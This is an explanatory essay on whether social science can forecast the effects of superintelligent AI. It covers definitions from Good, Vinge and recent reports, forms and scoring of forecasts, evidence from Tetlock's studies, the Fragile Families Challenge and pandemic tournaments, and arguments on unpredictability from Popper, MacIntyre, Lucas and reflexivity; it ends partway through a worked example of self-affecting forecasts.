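# Can social science forecast the effects of AI systems that exceed human comprehension?

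## What is being forecast, and what would count as a forecast?

Social forecasting is the attempt to predict how work, wealth, power, institutions and daily life will change. Economists forecast employment, demographers forecast populations and political scientists forecast elections. They all study societies in which people make the decisions and are about as capable from one decade to the next. Superintelligence, meaning an AI system or a collective of them that far exceeds human performance in nearly all fields, would break that pattern. Whether social science could forecast its effects depends a good deal on what is being forecast and in what form, because some forms of forecast are much harder to make than others.

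### Good's machine and Vinge's wall

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1965). Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought that a theory of the human brain would explain part of its behaviour. He declined to speculate about its successors because machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

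Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he added that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way". He gave a deadline and a rough probability for the machine's arrival but said almost nothing specific about how society would change.

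In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models of human affairs stop working and must be discarded. In his view, writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out concretely what technology may do, encountered this point first, as "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable, which no longer seemed millions of years away. He compared this change to the evolution of human intelligence. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that minds able to run such experiments much faster still would surpass humans by as much as humans have surpassed other animals.

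Vinge inferred limits on human foresight from the gap in ability between humans and superhuman entities, an inference later writers dispute. He did not apply it strictly himself. In the same essay, he described human extinction as one possibility, expected the new world to have plenty of niches for automation of roughly human ability, and suggested that strongly superhuman entities would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow. He hedged these claims, but he would have had no grounds for any of them if that world were wholly unforeseeable.

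### AGI and superintelligence

Good compared his machine with one person at a time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses a much higher standard and separates two levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as intelligent as one person, defined more concretely as performing at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Current models already outperform people in many respects but aren't general enough to qualify, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks from the day it appeared.

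Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. As a benchmark, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat such groups, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could in principle build a superintelligence, give it the problem, and so match any machine. Millions of instances working in parallel would also count as a single superintelligence.

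The thresholds are deliberately loose because Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, with no natural point where AGI stops. They base this on a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance across all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. For a social forecaster, the looseness matters less than what the definition omits. It covers performance on tasks, but not who controls the system, what it costs to run, what its owners use it for, or whether people can follow what it does. A system might meet the definition whether experts could understand its methods afterwards or nobody could.

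Nobody has shown that a general superintelligence exists, although some prominent people said in late November 2026 that it did. The claims followed an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Press accounts conflict on the status of the proof. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported on 23 November that mathematicians were still scrutinising it. Two days later, Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described the hypothesis as unsolved, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) then called the proof machine-verified. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk,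 Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote only that superintelligence "is arriving", and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think it may come as soon as next year. Current systems are strong but uneven. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Outlook India notes that AI systems still make basic errors in multi-step projects and that none has yet developed its own successor without human help. Even a confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show superhuman performance in only one field, while the definition requires it in virtually all fields.

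### Capability, deployment and transformation

People who disagree about the future of AI are often forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models and checked by the researchers, distinguishes three of them. Capability is reached when the first system can do the task in question, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include that capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" and someone who predicts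 no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Forecasts can differ widely depending on what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that the median respondent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers put machines that outperform humans at every task at 2047, and the full automation of labour at 2116. Part of the 69-year gap makes sense, because full automation requires firms to put the machines to work, but part may be an effect of wording. Different framings of the same definition moved the answers by ten to fifteen years, which suggests that respondents did not hold very firm views about either date.

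The delay between the stages is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users two months after its launch, because software spreads over existing networks and needs no new factories. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might shorten the delay by helping with its own deployment.

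A forecast of social transformation therefore contains the other two forecasts, whether or not the forecaster writes them down. For a change that a given AI capability brings about through its use, the probability is a product:

P(capability) × P(deployment, given capability) × P(transformation, given both)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 60% to AGI by some date, 50% to wide deployment within the following decade if AGI arrives, and 50% to a large fall in employment if firms deploy it widely. The chance of the whole sequence is 15%. If all three estimates are ten percentage points too high, the correct figure is 8%, and if all three are ten points too low, it is about 25%, roughly three times as much. Social scientists have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive, but they can contribute to the other two estimates because they already study how firms adopt a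 technology and how workers, voters and governments respond.

"Deployment" has to mean the kind of use needed to produce the effect being forecast. Wages across an economy will not change until many employers have changed how they work. But a cyberattack capability could do damage even if only a few people have access to it, so Sarma and colleagues want safety measures to follow evidence of capability, whereas labour policy can wait for economic data.

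### The forms a forecast can take

The most familiar form is the point forecast, which names a single value, often a date. Vinge opened his 1993 essay with one, predicting the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Later in the essay, after acknowledging a correspondent's remark that enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, he gave a range instead, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Hardly any point forecast of a date is exactly right, so it is more useful to measure how far off it was. A range fails if the event falls outside it, and Vinge's still has a few years left. Either kind of forecast can be impossible to judge if the target is vague enough for people to argue about whether the event has happened, as Musk and LeCun did in November.

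A probability forecast attaches a number to an outcome. Good's "more probable than not" is a loose example, since it covers any probability above 50%. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his forecast but does not refute it, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. A single outcome can refute only a probability of zero or one. Testing any other probability requires a longer series of forecasts by the same person or method.

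Forecasters can also make a claim that depends on a condition. Genewein and colleagues suppose that better hardware and more efficient algorithms keep cutting the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by three quarters each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, and they conclude that the kind of cognitive work today's systems can do would become a cheap commodity. Such a forecast is wrong if the condition holds and the result does not follow. They note that this could happen in competitive settings such as cyber-defence, where both sides may need the newest and most expensive models however cheap the old ones become. If costs stop falling, the reasoning goes untested. Sarma and colleagues would still like to see more conditional forecasts, since a flat 20% chance of some event gives an official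 little help in judging whether a particular decision would change it.

A scenario describes one possible course of events in enough detail for people to plan around it. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) presented the singularity as one of several scenarios, though he thought it the most likely of those that were not disasters. Events cannot falsify a scenario that nobody claimed would come true, but a set of scenarios can still fail its users by leaving out what actually happens. It can also mislead them, because detail makes a story more convincing even though each added detail makes it less probable. Military planners use scenarios to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan although they disagree about how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AGI forecasts similarly.

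The most modest kind of forecast is an exclusion, a claim only about what will not happen. According to Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system. One counterexample can refute an exclusion, but the more common problem is that safe exclusions rule out very little. For example, no signal will travel faster than light, with or without superintelligence, but that is compatible with every conceivable level of wages and every form of government.

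Distinguishing these forms of forecast makes Vinge's thesis more precise. If he is right that the old models fail, a point forecast of, say, unemployment ten years after superintelligence is worthless, and so is any probability from those models. We could still use physics to rule out some outcomes. We could also use scenarios to prepare, although we couldn't know whether we had listed them all.

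### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually estimate a probability by starting with a reference class, a set of past cases that supplies a starting frequency. To estimate the chance that a new restaurant will close within a year, a forecaster would start with how often other new restaurants in the same city do, then adjust for what is special about this one. The effects of superintelligence have no obvious reference class. Electrification is one candidate, and it suggests decades of slow adjustment. Genewein and colleagues note that some writers expect AGI to matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone. Vinge thought the only good analogy was the rise of humankind, but a single case can't supply a frequency. Most of the disagreement about the forecast therefore comes from the choice of reference class, which forecasters make before they calculate anything.

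Once outcomes are known, the Brier score measures how close the probabilities came. For *N* questions, with *p* as the stated probability and *o* as the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is the score for answering "I don't know" to a yes-or-no question. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily and removes any incentive to exaggerate. If an event's true chance is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when the forecaster states *q* itself. The remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*), reflects uncertainty in the event and does not depend on the forecast.

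Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose 50 of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another gives 80% to half of the questions, of which 40 turn out "yes", and 20% to the other half, of which 10 do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.16 because she could tell the likelier events from the less likely ones.

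Both measures need many resolved questions, and no questions about the social effects of superintelligence have resolved. Sarma and colleagues report that community forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, have been well calibrated on resolved questions, but they warn that a good record on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented transformation. A forecaster's score on ordinary social questions that have already resolved is the closest thing to a track record available.

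## How accurate are social scientists' forecasts of ordinary social change?

Researchers have scored social forecasts since the 1980s, and accuracy varies a lot with the question. Experts usually do better than chance, but they have much more trouble beating simple rules, such as predicting no change.

### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of conflict between states. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example that economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.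 The study concentrated on forecasts one, three and five years ahead.

Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing and with simple algorithms that always predicted more of the same. The average expert was slightly more accurate than the guesses and slightly less accurate than the algorithms, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The experts fell into two overlapping groups. Tetlock called the group that did much worse "hedgehogs", because they explained events with one big idea, and the other group "foxes", because they drew on many.

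*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the common reading of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as proof that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. It reports that the experts in the book struggled to beat people from other fields and had trouble beating base rates (the past frequencies of an event) for changes of leader, policy and macroeconomic indicators. Accuracy also fell as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the outcome. The book had no data on whether forecasts beyond five years were futile.

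Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then tested whether forecasters could improve. Their Good Judgment Project won a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, so that forecasters couldn't score well by predicting near-certainties.

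In the project's experiments, about an hour of training in probability reduced errors by roughly a tenth. Volunteers also did better when they worked in teams and revised their forecasts often. Averaging many forecasts, with extra weight given to people with good records, improved accuracy further. The project also put each year's best performers, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Most of these methods depend on having many questions and learning the answers soon. The questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away, so the results are evidence only about short-range forecasting.

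### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well detailed data about ordinary families could predict what later happened to them. The challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine, which gave 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families. Participants in the challenge had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", whether the family suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training.

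The organisers gave out the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for testing. This was easier than a true forecast, because participants could learn from some 15-year-olds when they predicted the others. A total of 160 teams made valid submissions, many of them with machine-learning methods. Salganik and colleagues scored them with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ (*y* − *ȳ*)²

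*y* is what happened to a family, *ŷ* is the prediction, and *ȳ* is the average outcome among the families in the training data. Predicting that average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression with four variables, which beat many of the 160 teams. Those variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus the outcome itself or a similar measure when the child was nine.

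An R² of 0.05 is a very small gain. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Giving every family a 6% chance of eviction would produce a Brier score of about 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 would improve that to about 0.054. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a 2025 paper on measuring predictive accuracy, warns against comparing R² across these outcomes, because layoffs (21%) and job training (23%) were much more common than evictions. So the similar scores don't show that the outcomes were equally hard to predict, although none of them was easy.

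All the teams tended to fail on the same families. Their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that a cleverer algorithm would not have helped much. To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families and concentrated on the children's grades. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

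E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The first part, irreducible error, is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. No algorithm can remove it without different data. The second part, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for such people.

The interviews revealed many sources of the first kind of error. One girl's father died after the last survey before the test, her mother became depressed, and her schoolwork got much worse. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for one boy, but he reported 1.75. His grades were low because he was attending an online school that term from the basement, where he played video games. The next year he got As. Surveys could in principle have recorded some of the other causes, such as an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready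 for school each morning. But adding variables to reduce this kind of error can increase the other kind, because each one makes the averages harder to learn from a limited number of families. The teams had only 2,121 training cases for grades.

These results concern individuals, and societies can be easier to predict than the people in them. It may be impossible to predict which households will suffer a layoff, but across millions of households chance events largely cancel out, and the layoff rate may hardly change from one year to the next. This averaging fails when one event affects everyone at once.

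### A test during the pandemic

COVID-19 was such an event, and a study during the pandemic directly tested how well social scientists predict society-wide trends. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, asked teams of researchers to predict monthly values of up to 12 American trends. These covered life satisfaction, positive and negative feeling on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and several measures of racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and made 359 forecasts for the year from May 2020. In the second, held six months later, 120 teams received the newer data and made 546 forecasts for the remaining six months.

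The organisers compared the scientists with 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn from the past. They scored each team by dividing its average error by the average error from predicting, in the earlier data, that each month would match the last. A score below 1 means the team's average error was the smaller of the two. In the first tournament, the scientists' average score was above 1 for nine of the 12 trends, partly because the scores compared errors in a pandemic year with errors in calmer ones.

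The other comparisons are fairer because all the forecasts covered the same months. The scientists beat all three statistical methods on only one trend in the first tournament and five in the second. Their error in forecasting polarisation in the second tournament was about twice that of the straight-line forecast. They had no overall advantage over the public either. They did significantly better than the public on four trends, but a second statistical analysis found substantial evidence of a difference on only one of these, life satisfaction.

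Teams that used past data in their models were more accurate than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament only the teams that used data beat the public. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams were also slightly more accurate if a member had published on the topic or had taken part in earlier forecasting tournaments. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

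Forecasts improved when teams had more recent data. Among teams that took part in both tournaments, forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021 had an average score of 2.54 when made in May 2020 and 1.99 when made in the autumn. The shorter horizon probably doesn't explain the improvement, because errors within the first tournament were larger in the first six months than in the last six. Many teams had stayed close to the latest figures from before the pandemic, so they missed the sudden changes of the summer and then did better as some trends moved back towards their old levels.

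The Forecasting Collaborative offers several explanations for the poor results. Laboratory studies may exaggerate effects that are small in everyday life, findings about individuals may not hold for whole societies, and few social scientists are trained in forecasting. The organisers also acknowledge that it may be unreasonable to expect theories from a fairly stable post-war period to work in a once-in-a-century health crisis. But they had chosen these trends because existing theories predicted how disease or isolation would affect them. If those theories helped so little during a pandemic, social scientists have reason to doubt that they would work well after a much larger change.

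### Explanation without prediction

One reply is that social scientists mainly try to explain, so forecasting contests test them on the wrong task. Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues write that their field has traditionally preferred plausible causal explanations and paid little attention to predictive accuracy, though they want researchers to pursue both. Researchers had already used the data behind the Fragile Families Challenge in more than 750 journal articles, and Salganik and colleagues ask how so much apparent understanding could produce such weak predictions. One possible answer is that prediction is a poor measure of understanding. For example, we learn something from a careful description of the wealth gap between black and white Americans even if we can't use it to predict any one person's wealth.

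I find that example's logic sound for description, but the reply still concedes a lot.

A theory may correctly explain why something happened without helping to predict what happens next. If so, a good account of how earlier machines affected wages doesn't by itself support a forecast about superintelligence. Causal research can show what a policy or technology did where researchers studied it. Applying the result elsewhere assumes that the same causes will work the same way there, which is itself a prediction.

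Salganik and colleagues also consider the possibility that researchers' understanding is poor, or that it is correct but lacks a theory of why these outcomes are so hard to predict. The sociologist Sara McLanahan, another of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

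Researchers can also predict outcomes that they cannot explain. In 2025, *Large language models predict cognition and education* reported that essays by people born in Britain in 1958 could predict psychological and educational outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, and sometimes better. The study does not establish why the essays predicted these outcomes so well, or whether the method would work for pupils today. Explanation still matters when the subject of a forecast is about to change, because it is hard to tell when a method will stop working without knowing why it works.

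### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Knowledge of causes seems to have helped in one study of much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters for the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secession and changes to national borders. The last forecasts could not be checked until 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasts a reasonable chance of being accurate.

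The table gives the Brier scores, averaged over the three horizons, and the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The AUC figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators.

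| Subject | Forecasters | Brier score | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Borders and secession | Others | 0.092 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The Brier scores are low partly because most of the events never happened. Someone who answered every nuclear question with the overall frequency would have scored about 0.078. The specialists still did much better. Over 25 years they gave Pakistan an average probability of 71% and North Korea 72%, while the other forecasters gave each about 50%. On border questions, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions.

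The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that "causal regularity" explains the difference. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can check for them, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Expertise should help most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them.

This is thin evidence for long-range forecasting. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and the nuclear events all came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, but it had not become one by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues think the specialists would have kept their advantage if Iran had built a bomb, but would have quickly lost it if that bomb had led other countries in the region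 to build their own.

### When social forecasting works

Social forecasts have done best when the outcome had a clear measure, past cases supplied a base rate, the causes stayed fairly stable, and forecasters could learn from quick answers to repeated questions. Few successful forecasts had all four advantages. The nuclear specialists, for example, waited up to 25 years for answers, but they were forecasting something that changed slowly and had well-known causes.

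Some outcomes would still be measurable under superintelligence, since statistical agencies could presumably go on counting jobs and recording wages. Progress toward superintelligence is harder to measure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) contrasts general machine intelligence, which had no agreed measure, with chess, where players have numerical ratings. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in computers' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Vague wording can also make forecasts of social outcomes hard to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes. For example, nobody could score "AI will transform work", but a forecast of the employment rate in a given year is easy to check.

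Superintelligence also has no obvious reference class from which to calculate a base rate. The nuclear forecasters had an easier choice, because the next candidate would be another state making much the same decision. In 42 country forecasts drawn from their list of plausible candidates, there were five changes of status over 25 years, or 12%.

Stable causes are also what allow a forecaster to extend a short-range estimate into a long-range one. If an event has a constant and independent probability *f* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

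P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years and a 63% chance in a century. The formula fails if the annual chance, *f*, changes, and superintelligence might change it for wars, discoveries and business failures all at once. Forecasting over a shorter period might not help much. Genewein and colleagues' definition implies a system that could do ten years of work by a large group of experts in about one year. If laws and firms changed at anything like that speed, a one-year forecast could be as hard as a ten-year forecast is now. If they adapted slowly, ordinary methods might keep working for longer.

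Forecasters cannot check their forecasts about the period after superintelligence until it begins, and by then it may be too late for those forecasts to inform some decisions. Meanwhile, they can practise on earlier effects of AI, such as next year's employment in occupations that already use it, and learn which of their methods are more accurate than extending the past trend in a straight line. A good record on those questions would be a reason to trust their next forecast of the same kind.

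## Are there reasons in principle why social change cannot be predicted?

Several philosophers and economists have argued that some social changes would stay unpredictable even if better data, training and methods improved the forecasting record, because those changes depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, or because people react to policies and to the forecasts themselves. These arguments are strong, but most rule out fewer forecasts than they first appear to.

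### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against the view that social science should find laws of historical development and use them to foretell a society's future. He thought his early arguments, which he dated to 1935, had shown only that this was a poor method. In the preface to the 1957 book, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons":

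1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's second premise is about the content of future discoveries, so people can still predict that science will progress, as they often do. Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full, with good grounds for believing it, would have made the discovery this year. Popper held that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The same goes for a whole society, since its forecasters are part of it.

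The conclusion is too broad if "the course of history" means everything that happens. New knowledge affects some outcomes much more than others. The number of 40-year-olds in a country twenty years from now depends mostly on how many 20-year-olds live there today. Popper accepted forecasts of this kind. He wrote that his argument left room for predicting what would happen under stated conditions, as economists do when they test a theory. Forecasters can also predict that engineers will make denser computer chips without knowing how. But such a forecast extends a trend, and Popper warned that trends are not laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and one that has held for centuries can end within a decade.

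If machines produced the new knowledge, the second premise would apply to them as well, so a superintelligence could not predict its own future discoveries. It might still predict some human discoveries, because Popper's proof covers only self-prediction, and a system far ahead of human scientists might already know what they would find in the next ten years.

Much faster research would strengthen the first premise, because new knowledge could affect many outcomes that now change too slowly to matter over the period of a forecast. Even the forecast of the number of 40-year-olds assumes that medicine will change death rates only gradually.

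### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up Popper's argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) to explain why social scientists had found no laws like those of physics. Social scientists keep generalisations that have known counterexamples, and nobody can say exactly when these generalisations hold. MacIntyre attributed this to four permanent sources of unpredictability in human affairs, rather than to the immaturity of social science. He concluded that a social scientist who expects to find laws like those of physics has misunderstood the subject.

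The first source of unpredictability is radically new ideas. MacIntyre imagines a person in the Stone Age who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, he has to describe one, and in doing so he invents it. If machines were the inventors, people might lack the concepts to understand an invention even after it appeared.

The second reason is that people can't predict their own decisions before they make them. An outside observer may predict my decisions, but can't predict their own, and some of those may affect mine. AI systems differ from people because engineers can run a copy of a system on the same inputs and see what it does. This works best in a controlled test. Outside one, nobody knows all the inputs in advance, and an agent that learns of a prediction may set out to defy it, as the philosopher Michael Scriven argued.

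MacIntyre's third source of unpredictability is strategy. Rivals try to predict one another while hiding their own plans, and they may not even agree on what they are competing over. Superintelligent rivals could presumably do both better than people can. If a single system or company came to dominate, there would be fewer rivals to predict, but the forecast would depend heavily on that actor's decisions.

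The last source of unpredictability is accident. MacIntyre repeats an old suggestion that the Roman Empire would not have been founded if Cleopatra's nose had been a different length, because Mark Antony would not have fallen for her. AI systems would not remove accidents and might make some of them matter more. Millions of copies of one system could all make the same mistake on the same day, so their errors would not cancel out.

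MacIntyre did not think that social life was chaotic. He allowed four kinds of regularity:

- People keep to schedules, so others know when shops will open and trains will run.
- Statistics reveal stable patterns, such as more colds in winter, even when nobody knows the cause.
- Nature has regularities that limit what people can do.
- Social life has causal regularities of its own, such as the effect of social class on schooling.

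Superintelligence would not change the laws of nature, which are one of the four sources of predictability in social life that MacIntyre identifies. The other three are shared schedules, statistical regularities and causal regularities in social life. These depend on what people and institutions do, so they would be only as stable as the institutions themselves. MacIntyre's argument gives no estimate of how long they would remain stable. It also does little to rule out probability forecasts, since a forecaster can be well calibrated about elections without knowing any law of politics.

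### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a narrower argument about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models were estimated from data on how people behaved under past policies, and that behaviour depended partly on what people expected the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the behaviour, so the old estimates can't reliably predict its effects.

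An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years inflation varies around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. A statistician who knows nothing about expectations will find that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and this formula will fit the data perfectly. It suggests that the government can lower unemployment to 3% by raising inflation to 6%. The government does so, and the policy works until people come to expect 6% inflation. Unemployment then goes back to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%.

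Lucas wanted economists to build their models from things that a policy change would not affect, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. Superintelligence would change the available technology, so this approach would be harder to apply. Estimates of how quickly laid-off workers find new jobs, for instance, come from decades in which employers still needed people for most tasks. Workers who expected that need to disappear might save more, train for different jobs or vote for different parties.

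Still, the critique doesn't show that every old relationship will break, or how much any of them will change. Relationships that depend little on expectations may survive. In the example, an economist who knew the true rule could have predicted the policy's failure and the final unemployment rate. The critique is a much stronger objection to extending correlations into a new period than to forecasting from a correct account of why people behave as they do.

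### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can change people's expectations just as a policy can, a property called reflexivity. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", using the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. Forecasts can also defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, after which drivers who have read the prediction fill it.

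Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern used this effect to argue that economic forecasting was impossible. He wrote that an authoritative public forecast causes economic activity that changes the outcome and so makes the forecast invalid. But the forecast is invalid only if the changed outcome differs from it, and a forecaster can sometimes prevent this by allowing for the public's reaction in advance.

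In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, which can alter events. They showed that a public prediction of prices can still be correct. Herbert Simon showed the same year that this also holds for elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one behind. Let *F* be a published forecast between 0 and 100, and *R*(*F*) the outcome that follows, measured on the same scale. The forecast is right if *R*(*F*) = *F*. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. So if *R* has no jumps (is continuous), the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one forecast from 0 to 100.

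Suppose that an agency forecasts the percentage of jobs that an industry will lose to AI. Firms and workers react to the forecast, so the actual losses are:

*R*(*F*) = 30 − *F*/2

A private forecast of 30 would be right. If the agency published it, losses would fall to 15 and the forecast would be wrong. Publishing a forecast of *F* reduces losses by *F*/2, so the correct public forecast solves *F* = 30 − *F*/2, which gives *F* = 20.

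An agency that didn't know the formula could find this answer by trial and error if the situation repeated. It might publish 30 and observe 15, then publish 15 and observe 22.5, then publish 22.5 and observe 18.75, and so on towards 20. With a stronger reaction, such as *R*(*F*) = 60 − 2*F*, the correct forecast is again 20, but trial and error moves away from it. A forecast of 21 produces 18, a forecast of 18 produces 24, and a forecast of 24 produces 12.

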